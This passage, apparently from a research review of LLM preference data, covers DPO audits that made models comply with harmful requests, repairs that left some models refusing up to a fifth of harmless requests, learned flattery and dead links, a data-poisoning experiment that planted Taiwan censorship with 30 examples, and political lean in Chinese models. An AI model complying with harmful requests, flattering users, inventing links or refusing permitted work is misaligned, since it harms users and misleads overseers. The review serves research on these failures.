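| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% → 21.7% | 11.2% → 1.2% | 40.4 → 43.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% → 19.7% | 11.6% → 2.4% | 50.7 → 62.3 |

All four models became generally more compliant. The small Olmo model gave slightly more harmful answers but far fewer needless refusals, which looks like a reasonable trade. The loss of safety in the two largest models is harder to excuse.

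Safety tests by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had shown less of a problem. In the Olmo 3 report, the 32B Instruct model's safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9 during DPO, while the 7B model's rose slightly, from 89.5 to 89.9. Goodfire's combined safety score fell from 90.4 to 81.5 for the 32B model and from 87.4 to 83.0 for the 7B model. The two scores probably average different tests, and an average that gives credit for answering harmless requests can hide a rise in harmful answers. Ai2 (2026) has since acknowledged the regression and described how Goodfire traced part of it to individual preference pairs.

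The evidence is against blaming Qwen for this. Harmful answers rose most steeply in Tülu 3 70B, whose preference data the institute had made with a judge and a pool of models. Goodfire had also found the problem earlier in OLMo 2 7B, which learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the pairs that Goodfire's detector flagged reduced this behaviour by 63%. Swapping their labels, so that the refusal became the chosen answer, reduced it by 78%.

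A more likely cause is that several kinds of preference data penalize refusals. A judge told to reward helpfulness may mark them down, and delta learning will penalize them wherever the small model refuses more readily than the large one. Goodfire sorted the pairs by content, not by author, so its audit can't show how much the Qwen pairs contributed. The data is public, so anyone could find out by comparing a model trained on the Qwen pairs with one trained on the GPT-judged pairs.

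### Two repairs and what they cost

The two more successful repairs start by measuring how strongly each answer resembles a refusal. Bhalla and colleagues took the average difference between the fine-tuned model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts as a "refusal direction", then scored each answer by how far it pointed in that direction.

Filtering, the simpler repair, removes the pairs whose rejected answer looks most like a refusal compared with the chosen one. The researchers dropped 5% of the data, about 13,000 of the Olmo pairs.

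The other repair, reward shaping, keeps every pair but changes the DPO loss to

loss = −log σ( m + λ · (s⁺ − s⁻) )

Here m is the usual DPO margin between the two implicit rewards, and s⁺ and s⁻ are the standardised refusal scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The researchers made λ negative. At the start of training m is zero, so without the λ term every pair would have a weight of 0.5. With λ = −2, the setting for Olmo 3.1 32B, a pair whose rejected answer scores one point higher for refusal gets a weight of 0.12. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, the weight is 0.88. The model therefore learns more from pairs that reward refusal than from pairs that reward compliance.

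| Model | Filtering: harmful answers | Filtering: harmless requests refused | Shaping: harmful answers | Shaping: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.8% | 6.8% | 1.4% | 19.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.1% | 2.4% | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 15.6% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 5.0% | 6.0% | 0.3% | 14.4% |

Neither repair changed general ability by much more than a point compared with ordinary DPO. Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping because it reduces harmful answers most and lets a developer choose how strongly to apply it. But after reward shaping, three of the four models refused more harmless requests than they had before DPO, and the small Olmo model refused nearly a fifth of them. Filtering looks like the better choice for most developers because it left all four models better than before DPO on both measures, though Llama's reduction in harmful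 answers was negligible.

These are also the best results from each kind of repair. For the two smallest models, the researchers tried several settings and reported the best one, which somewhat inflates the results. Goodfire is building the method into a product it sells, so an outside replication would be useful.

### Fan fiction, physics and invented links

The second version of the method, which starts from prompts, found behaviour that hardly anyone would have thought to test for. In one set of pairs, the prompts ask for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen answers describe the scene in detail, and the rejected ones are polite refusals. In another set, people ask about physics, and the chosen answer opens by praising the question.

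A third set contains requests for resources on sensitive subjects such as discrimination in healthcare, and the chosen answers are full of links. The last set contains questions about which research dataset suits a project. Both answers name the right dataset, but the chosen one also describes it, while the rejected one often does not. Training on such pairs could help a model recognise the benchmarks that developers later use to test it.

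Bhalla and colleagues wrote 100 test prompts for each behaviour and measured it in Llama 3.1 8B after training on the Olmo data.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a benchmark from a description without its name | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Links that did not work, in answers on sensitive subjects | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for users who ask nonsensical physics questions (1–7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
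| Typical features of the fan fiction (1–7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

The dead links are the most worrying result, because a reader looking for help would find four of them in a typical answer. Flattery increased only slightly, and only in physics. Broader flattery tests barely changed, so a developer relying on them would have missed the increase.

The repairs mostly failed. Only the reduction in dead links, from 412 to 354, was statistically reliable, and it required removing 9,732 pairs, almost 4% of the data. Removing the whole set of fan-fiction prompts left the model's tendency toward the genre slightly stronger, at 3.91, than ordinary DPO had. Bhalla and colleagues later found many more of these stories in the institute's fine-tuning data. The model had therefore learned the genre before preference training, and they suspect that other pairs, perhaps ones that reward vivid writing in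 general, were enough to bring it out.

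## Political lean in Chinese models and whether it passes to others

Alibaba, whose Qwen models generated much of Olmo 3's training data, must follow Chinese rules on what a chatbot may say about politics. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that many Chinese models lean towards the Chinese government's positions, though some openly criticise the government. Far fewer people have studied whether a foreign developer's model picks up that lean when it is trained with a Chinese reward model or on a Chinese model's answers.

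### The rules and where companies apply them

The central rules are the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), summarising an East Asia Forum article, reports that the measures require any public-facing model to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a state security review. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan, also cites the 2017 Cybersecurity Law and 2020 provisions on online content, which mandate filtering and penalise companies that fail to comply.

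A company can comply by filtering questions and answers on its own servers, or by training the model to give acceptable answers, which changes the weights that other people download. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (*R1dacted*, 2025) collected about 10,000 questions that are censored by R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but that three American models do not treat as harmful. R1 usually skipped its reasoning and gave a stock statement, for instance that Taiwan has always been part of China, and it refused outright in under 3% of cases. Naseh and colleagues report that the version people run on their own machines is also censored.

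The evidence on R1 is not entirely consistent. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1's answers to 100 China-related questions with those of mostly Western models. It found that R1's answers stood out, but those from the copy hosted by Amazon did not. Amazon may have used different settings, or the measure may have been too coarse to detect any remaining difference.

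Qwen's political lean seems to come from post-training, the stages after pretraining. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the pretrained-only version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the internal activity of the instruction-tuned version on harmless text. Afterward, the two versions' internal activity differed on politically sensitive questions about China but matched on other subjects. The same procedure produced no such gap in Llama 2.

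The public never sees a reward model's output, so the 2023 measures, as IANS describes them, do not clearly cover reward models. But a company whose chatbot must comply has a good reason to train it with a reward model that favours compliant answers.

### The Vals AI comparison

In October 2026, Vals AI, an American company that tests models, compared Chinese models with others on hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China (Ozerov, 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*). The questions covered facts, opinions and judgements about what is right. The models answered in their own words, in English, Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese, Russian or Spanish. In some runs, Vals told the model that it was working inside a company in the United States, mainland China, Russia or Taiwan.

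The score for "pro-China lean" runs from −1 to +1. An answer leans towards China if it agrees with official positions, describes the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic point of view, or sides with government authority on a question of principle. Mixed answers score 0. The second criterion could count a true statement as lean if it flatters the government, so the score partly measures distance from liberal-democratic opinion.

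A model's score also depends on how refusals are counted, which Vals lets readers choose. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers the other 60 critically. It scores −0.6 if refusals count as 0, −0.2 if they count as +1, and −1 if they are left out.

The main chart lists 25 models, ten of them Chinese, in what looks like a ranking, although Vals does not label it as one. DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max come first, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.7 come last. If it is a ranking, a model's nationality only roughly predicts its position. Solar Pro 4, a South Korean model, is above four of the Chinese models, and the Chinese MiMo V2.6 Pro is below three American ones.

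Some Chinese models criticised their government directly. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and others. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated the Chinese government's narratives. In routine work, some of them, including OpenAI's newest image model, inserted terms implying that Taiwan is part of China.

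Most recent Chinese models rarely refused and tended to endorse the official position instead. DeepSeek's latest model was the exception. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) also found an unusually large gap in DeepSeek V4 Flash, which complied with 96% of requests involving harmless political claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. Ten of the 19 models tested dropped by less than 10 points.

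Most models, including American ones, also gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the differences between languages were much larger in Chinese models. Telling a model that it worked in the United States generally reduced the lean towards China, as did running Chinese models inside software for coding agents. If a developer collected a Chinese model's answers to English coding questions, those answers would therefore probably show less of the lean than a test in Chinese would suggest.

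Test results differ on whether language affects the answers. *Controlling information in the age of AI* covered about 30 topics with three Chinese chatbots and found almost identical answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. Evidence on the trend also conflicts. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) is "deepening with every new model". That is hard to reconcile with Vals's chart, where R1, a model from January 2025, ranks first.

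Vals says it wants to help users, companies and governments decide whether to adopt a model. It benefits commercially from demand for such tests, but has no obvious commercial interest in a particular result.

### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a more direct interest. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, its job includes evaluating Chinese models and looking for "malign foreign influence". When CAISI published its results on DeepSeek in September 2025, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

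CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The political part had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading CCP narratives as the American ones. The underlying percentages are fairly small. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that DeepSeek V3.1 matched such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2–3% for the American models. CAISI ran the downloadable weights itself, so DeepSeek's own servers could not have filtered the answers.

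CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with more questions and a longer list of official talking points. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model aligned with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, similar to a DeepSeek model from earlier in 2025. It aligned with only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warns against comparing these scores with those from September. This measure may miss some of what Vals can count, because an outright refusal doesn't repeat any talking points.

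Two later NIST reports contain no political results. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers ability and cost, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking.

Published figures for Chinese models vary widely with the questions asked and how political lean is defined. The East Asia Forum article says that R1 refused or deflected about 85% of politically sensitive prompts. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and judged only 17–41% of their answers balanced. None of these percentages measures how often ordinary users' questions, or ordinary training prompts, would produce answers that follow the official line.

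### Nous Research's retraining of Qwen

If the lean is in the weights, further training may remove it. Nous Research, an American company that builds on open models, tried this with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and released the result, Arete-27B, in November 2026. *Introducing Arete-27B* (Nous Research, 2026) says the aim was to reinforce Western values. The company used an American model, Inkling, as the teacher and trained on 52.8 million tokens, according to *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B* (Razzaq, 2026).

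Nous wrote 803 test prompts in seven categories, including freedom of expression, surveillance and the environment. For each prompt it took two to four facts from a dated source article, along with the official Chinese framing of the subject. Grok 4.7 judged each answer without being told which model had written it. It checked whether the answer stated, missed or contradicted each fact, and had to quote a phrase before it could mark an answer as propaganda. An answer that quoted the official line to identify it as such did not count as propaganda.

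| Model | Facts (0–5) | Answers adopting the official line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.32 | 22% |
| Arete-27B | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| Inkling (the teacher) | 3.96 | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.39 | 16% |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 3.65 | 0.3% |

The number of prompts on which the model adopted the official line thus fell from about 177 to about seven. The rise in the fact score is less impressive, because an answer that contradicts even one fact scores 0. If every answer that stopped following the official line had gone from 0 to 3, that alone would have raised the average by 0.63, nearly the whole gain of 0.66. Some of those answers had already stated the facts while endorsing the state's conduct, so they account for less of the gain than that. Even so, Arete may mostly have stopped contradicting facts without learning many new ones.

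Nous does not claim that its retraining fixed everything connected with the old viewpoint. It cites studies in which Chinese models wrote less secure code when the work appeared to be for an American organisation, and its test does not measure that. The prompts come from English-language documents, so an obvious next check is to repeat the test in Chinese, where Vals found a stronger lean. The test also looks only for the Chinese state's line, so a model that repeated the American government's line would get a perfect propaganda score. Nous built both the model and the test and has an interest in showing that its retraining works, but it published the prompts, the facts and the judge's instructions, so others can check the results.

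Earlier attempts to remove the lean by retraining give some reason for caution. In 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, retrained DeepSeek R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics. Naseh and colleagues found that the new model, R1-1776, censored none of their 10,000 questions. But *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that a smaller version refused some of these topics again after its weights were compressed (stored less precisely to save memory). Ozerov likewise reports that the original lean "can still creep out" of retrained Qwen models. *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the lean.

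### Evidence that the lean passes to another model

Arete began as Qwen, so any political lean that remained was there from the start. With a borrowed reward model or set of answers, the lean would have to enter a model that did not already have it.

The closest evidence comes from distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to imitate a teacher's answers. DeepSeek trained six Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from R1. Naseh and colleagues gave these students the questions that R1 censors, and the students censored only 0.15–0.30% of the questions. The Llama students censored about 25 and 15 of the 10,030 questions. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites this work as showing that R1's censorship transfers to its students, but these figures hardly support that claim.

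Rager and colleagues tested the larger Llama student and got a different result. They made the model begin a list of forbidden topics, then asked it for help with each topic and recorded which ones it refused. It refused subjects that are sensitive for the CCP, often after cutting its reasoning short as R1 does. Both results may be right, because a method designed to find refusals will find them even if they are rare. Naseh and colleagues saw only a few refusals, and most of those concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions another study that found much more censorship in the Qwen students, so the rate of censorship remains unsettled.

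Naseh and colleagues also transferred the behaviour on purpose. They added censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture. With ten censored answers, the model censored 82% of new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. The censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects. Scores in mathematics and science barely fell, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the change. But Qwen is itself a Chinese model, and the 30 examples may have brought out a tendency that Alibaba had already trained into it. Repeating the experiment with Llama, an American model, would test this.

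In both experiments the student imitated whole answers. No published experiment seems to show the Chinese political line passing to another model through a reward model or preference pairs, or at least none is easy to find. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) audits reward models including Skywork's and InternLM2, both Chinese, but for social bias rather than political lean. The nearest thing to a test with preference pairs comes from a weak source, a hobbyist's model card. *Bubba Qwen3.6 27B LoRA 3ep* describes using 492 pairs to move a Qwen model away from official framing, not toward it. This suggests that pairs written for the purpose can shift a model's political lean, which fits what Bhatia and colleagues found for immigration and abortion.

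### What the audits imply for borrowed parts

The audits test chatbots on questions chosen for their sensitivity, whereas the content of a borrowed dataset depends on its prompts. Suppose one in 1,000 of a dataset's 200,000 prompts touches on Chinese politics, and the model that wrote the chosen answers adopts the official line in 22% of those cases, as Qwen3.8-27B did in Nous's test. The dataset would then contain 44 such answers, more than the 30 in the Taiwan experiment, but scattered among 200,000 examples instead of 1,000. Naseh and colleagues did not vary the amount of ordinary data, so their results cannot show whether the number or the proportion of such answers matters.

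As with Olmo 3's Qwen-written pairs, the same 44 answers should have less effect in DPO than in fine-tuning, unless the rejected answers are more critical of Beijing than the chosen ones.

Deleting every prompt about China might not remove Chinese official messaging from a dataset. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* found this messaging in answers about other countries' human rights, opposition and minorities. On politically sensitive topics, it appeared in about one in three of Kimi's answers and one in four of DeepSeek's. A filter that searches prompts for "China" or "Taiwan" would miss the answers about other countries, so a developer would have to screen the answers too.

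A student model may also pick up a trait from answers that never mention it, as a later section discusses. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), students trained on a teacher's answers to ordinary tasks took on some of its preferences between demographic groups. The low rates in most of R1's students suggest that little of R1's open censorship passed on this way, even with 800,000 examples. They are weaker evidence about subtler leanings, because Naseh and colleagues counted refusals and stock statements, not slanted answers that followed normal reasoning.

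A first test of reward models would take little effort, because Skywork-Reward-V2 comes in versions built on Qwen3 and on Llama. Anyone could have both versions score a factual and an official answer to the same question about Tiananmen or Xinjiang, matched for length and tone, and compare the gaps between the scores. If the Qwen versions consistently favoured the factual answer by less, that would suggest the base model was the source of the difference. Researchers could also check the reward model's internal features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a feature in Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 that responds to alignment with the Chinese government, and a reward model built on Qwen3 might still contain it. However, the opinions about countries in Starling's reward model did not pass to its policy, so even if the scores showed a clear lean, researchers would still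 need to test the policy.

### Chinese models trained on American answers

Borrowing in the other direction, by Chinese developers from American models, is much better documented. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that distillation from American models has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Beijing encourages distillation in general to make AI cheaper, though government documents contain no instruction to use American models.

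In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Qwen2.5-72B. In 2025, Alibaba's researchers described a more systematic method for languages other than Chinese. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write examples, then improved and graded the examples before training smaller Qwen models on them. American officials have complained that some of this training on other models' outputs, known as distillation, amounts to theft of intellectual property, while Chinese officials call it a standard technique.

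The cases Reuters describes concern skills such as programming and reasoning, and Reuters did not test whether values were also transferred. Some habits apparently were transferred. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told a congressional committee that DeepSeek V3 often identifies itself as ChatGPT. The institute campaigns on American technology policy, and V3 could also have learned this from ChatGPT conversations posted online. Still, the behavior fits Ryan and colleagues' finding that two Chinese chatbots were closer to American survey opinion than the models they started from.

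A Chinese model can therefore match Beijing's position on Taiwan, which its developer had a legal reason to train into it, and resemble GPT-4 on matters that regulators did not address. A Western developer who trains a model on Qwen's answers may be indirectly training it on some of OpenAI's judgements.

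## Reading the values in seven public preference datasets

A developer cannot tell which answers a preference dataset's labels reward just from knowing who made the dataset. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that automatically finds the main patterns in the labels, and applies it to seven public datasets. Some of these datasets reward opposite behaviour, above all when a user asks for something harmful.

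LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, collects votes from visitors to a website that compares chatbots. Crowdworkers labelled Anthropic's HH-RLHF. For PRISM and Community Alignment, people in several countries discussed values with chatbots and chose the answers they liked best. Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety. In the Reddit dataset, the comment with more upvotes counts as the better answer, and the preferences in the Tülu 3 mixture come largely from a model judge. Movva and colleagues removed non-English text and questions with a single right answer, such as mathematics problems.

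### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish between a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways its paired answers differ, and its expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict which answer the labellers chose. A dataset could contain many questions about marriage, but if both answers in every pair gave secular advice, we couldn't tell from the labels whether the labellers preferred secular or traditional advice. If some pairs instead offered one of each, and the labellers usually chose the secular answer, the dataset would express a preference for secular advice.

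What a dataset can measure therefore depends on who or what wrote the answers. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with "diverse values", and these differ much more in content, for example in whether they raise social justice or recommend traditional choices. A developer can check how the answers differ before paying for any labels. Bhatia and colleagues similarly attributed UltraFeedback's small effect on political opinions to the two answers in a pair usually taking the same side.

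### From two answers to a few features

The method starts with an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's gives a numerical record of how the answers differ, but people can't interpret it directly.

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Goodfire applied to a model's internal activity, makes the record readable. This small neural network learns to rebuild each record from a fixed stock of 32 features, using about four of them for a typical pair:

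e(A) − e(B) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

The left side contains the embeddings of answers A and B. Each d is a list of numbers the network learned for one feature, and each z is the amount of that feature in this pair. Most z values are zero. A positive value means answer A shows more of the feature, and a negative value means B does. Because the network can use only a few features per pair, it learns differences that recur across many pairs, such as one answer using emojis. Each dataset has its own autoencoder.

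GPT-5 then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference between the answers. To check this description, a smaller version of GPT-5 reads 300 other pairs and picks the answer in each that better fits the description. Movva and colleagues keep a feature only if these picks correlate reliably with its z values. About 20 of the 32 features per dataset pass.

The last step relates each feature to the labels:

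chance that the labeller chose A = σ( α + β·z + γ·ℓ )

Here ℓ is the difference in word count, and the regression estimates α, β and γ. Labellers often prefer longer answers, and refusals tend to be short. Without ℓ, the regression would count some of the labellers' dislike of short answers as dislike of refusals.

Movva and colleagues report each result as a change in win rate, which is answer A's predicted chance of beating answer B when A has the feature, minus its chance when B has it. Because they shuffled the order of the answers, a change of −31 points means an answer with the feature beats an equally long one without it about 34% of the time, compared with 50% if the feature made no difference.

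### Opposite judgements about refusing

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) | Pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate role-play | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
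| PKU-SafeRLHF | Explains how to commit or conceal wrongdoing | −30 | 19% |
| Tülu 3 mixture | Fulfils a request that violates content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 | 15% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |

LMArena's voters penalize refusals, while the labels in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF penalize compliance with harmful requests. A dataset's purpose explains this difference better than its country of origin. People bring requests to LMArena and presumably want them fulfilled, whereas Peking University built PKU-SafeRLHF to teach safety. LMArena and HH-RLHF are both American, but their preferences differ, and the preferences in the Chinese PKU-SafeRLHF are closer to those in HH-RLHF.

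The labels in the Tülu 3 mixture favour compliance, as LMArena's votes do, but less strongly.

In PKU-SafeRLHF, answers that recommend formal, institutional measures gain 8 points. This is weak evidence of the dataset's origin, or of anything else, because only seven of its 16 described features predict its labels reliably and eight have larger effects than this one. None of the 16 describes a political position.

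PRISM's labellers wanted chatbots to engage with controversial subjects without taking sides too firmly. Answers that declined to give an opinion lost 14 points, and those that asserted a definite opinion lost 8. HH-RLHF's labellers disliked answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, which lost 14 points. A model trained on those labels could learn to sound certain when it should not, and Movva and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on HH-RLHF made models more overconfident.

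### Mixing datasets that disagree

Developers often combine preference datasets. To see where the datasets might conflict, Movva and colleagues had a language model mark the same 12 features in 10,000 response pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised a response's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone raised the win rate on LMArena but lowered it in PRISM.

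The researchers warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect a model in unexpected ways, though they trained no models on mixtures. An example using the Bradley–Terry loss illustrates what might happen. Suppose labellers prefer a refusal to another answer 80% of the time in one dataset and 20% in another, on prompts that a reward model cannot tell apart. With equal numbers of pairs from each, the refusal wins half the time overall, and the best-fitting scores for the two answers are equal. With three times as many pairs from the first dataset, the refusal wins 65% of the time and scores about 0.6 points higher than the other answer. If the reward model were trained on the first dataset alone, the gap would be about 1.4 points. A developer who sets the proportions to maximise benchmark scores therefore also affects how often the model refuses.

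If the prompts in two datasets look different, their opposing preferences may not cancel out. A reward model could learn to favour refusals for the blunt questions about crime in one dataset and compliance for the role-play in another. Users might then be treated differently for similar requests, depending on the wording.

### Reversing a thousand LMArena labels

Because each feature has a value for every pair, Movva and colleagues could find the LMArena pairs in which voters had most clearly preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs, trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B on the original and changed data, and compared them on RewardBench 2. The model trained on the original labels scored 8.9% on the safety questions, where guessing would score 25%, and the model trained with 1,000 labels reversed scored 46.2%. Scores on the other skills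 tested did not change reliably.

This is a large effect for so few labels, but the repaired reward model still fails more than half of the safety questions. The researchers did not use it to train a policy, so the effect on a chatbot is unknown.

Reversing a label also replaces the voter's judgement with the researchers'. In one of the pairs where the feature was strongest, a user asked for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who had apparently eaten the other passengers. One model wrote it and the other refused. Developers would disagree about whether that refusal was correct or needlessly prudish. A developer who wants to stop only the dangerous answers would have to read the selected pairs before reversing their labels.

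LMArena's votes also determine a public ranking of chatbots. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with the 1,000 labels reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. Developers who tune their models to do well on the original ranking thus have some incentive to make them refuse less.

### How much of the signal the features capture

No method can predict labels perfectly, since people disagree and make mistakes. Movva and colleagues therefore compared their features with a reward model trained on the same labels. They measured both by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On HH-RLHF, the reward model scored 0.789 and the features 0.587, so the features achieved 30% of the reward model's gain over guessing. They achieved 77% of it on PRISM and 93% on LMArena, and the average over five datasets was 67%.

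By this measure, the description of LMArena is thus nearly complete, but the description of HH-RLHF misses most of what a reward model can learn from that dataset. One reason may be that the method uses only the answers, although the prompt often determines which answer is better. When the researchers added interactions between the prompt and the answers to a simpler model based directly on the embeddings, its score on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, still far below the reward model's.

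### Inverse constitutional AI

An alternative is to ask a language model why one answer was preferred over another. In constitutional AI, a model labels pairs of answers by following a written list of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does the reverse, recovering a list of principles from the labels.

A language model first reads individual pairs with their labels and proposes principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies every remaining principle to the pairs, and the method counts how often the resulting choices match the labels. The method drops principles that rarely apply or don't help reproduce the labels, and the best of the rest form the constitution.

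A good constitution should let a model reproduce labels that it has not seen. Language models already agree with most ordinary labels, so reproducing those is a weak test. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed the labels in a dataset of human judgements. The judging model agreed with 34% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 61% with one extracted from 324 other reversed pairs.

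The results also differ between datasets. Choosing the answer that put neutrality ahead of information matched 58% of the relevant labels in PRISM but 41% in Chatbot Arena.

Movva and colleagues compared their method with inverse constitutional AI on five datasets, taking each method's top ten findings for each dataset. Of their 50 features, 43 reliably predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from inverse constitutional AI. The principles were more general, and none captured the LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers. However, inverse constitutional AI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of its principles and four of the features remained reliable when both sets of findings went into the same regression. A careful auditor would probably run both methods.

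### Searching for individual bad labels

These two methods describe tendencies across a dataset. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Song, Watson and colleagues at Google look instead for individual records whose labels seem wrong. The name refers to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each member of a group with the average difference it makes by joining. Calculating it exactly for training data would mean retraining a model on every possible subset, so they use a substitute that needs no training.

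For each pair in HH-RLHF, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They had Qwen3.5-9B predict which answer the labeller chose, first with no example and then with each neighbouring pair and its label as an example. The effect of a neighbour is

log P(label | record, neighbour) − log P(label | record)

Song and colleagues averaged this over the 15 neighbours and compared the result with the neighbours' own averages. A very low score means that similar records made the label look less likely. A very high score usually means that Qwen initially gave the label a low probability, which the examples raised somewhat. They flagged the 8,500 most extreme of the 160,800 training records. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged record with the neighbour that contradicted it most and judged whether either label was wrong.

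This turned up 3,873 flawed records. The paper gives a similar example from the dataset's test set, in which a user who has had a few drinks asks whether it is safe to drive. The labeller preferred an answer that suggested trying to drive as a test over one that suggested taking a bus.

The total is not an estimate of all the errors in HH-RLHF. Gemini found fault with 32.4% of the flagged records, but also with 14.9% of records chosen at random. If the rate for random records held throughout, Gemini would fault about 24,000 records. The number of errors also depends heavily on how strict the judging is. Gemini confirmed 191 errors in the test set, but only 38 remained when Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 also had to agree.

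Correcting the training labels made little difference overall. After DPO on the corrected data, Qwen3.5-9B matched 68.96% of the original test labels, up from 68.45%.

More fundamentally, the method would mostly miss a bias that all the labels on a subject share, because it scores each record relative to its neighbours. It also relies on Alibaba's model to choose suspect records and Google's to judge them, under instructions that put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. A developer who repairs a dataset this way may replace some of the labellers' values with those of Alibaba and Google.

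### What the labels cannot show

A label does not record why the labeller chose an answer. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the labellers placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In one pair, a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer urged them to rent or buy second-hand. The labellers probably disliked the irrelevant advice, but a reward model could learn to penalise environmental concerns in general.

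The same difficulty arises with flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how often the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus how often it agreed less. The gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. But many of the gaps came from cases where the user was right, and agreeing in those cases is not flattery. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the result depends partly on whom the dataset's makers asked and how they asked.

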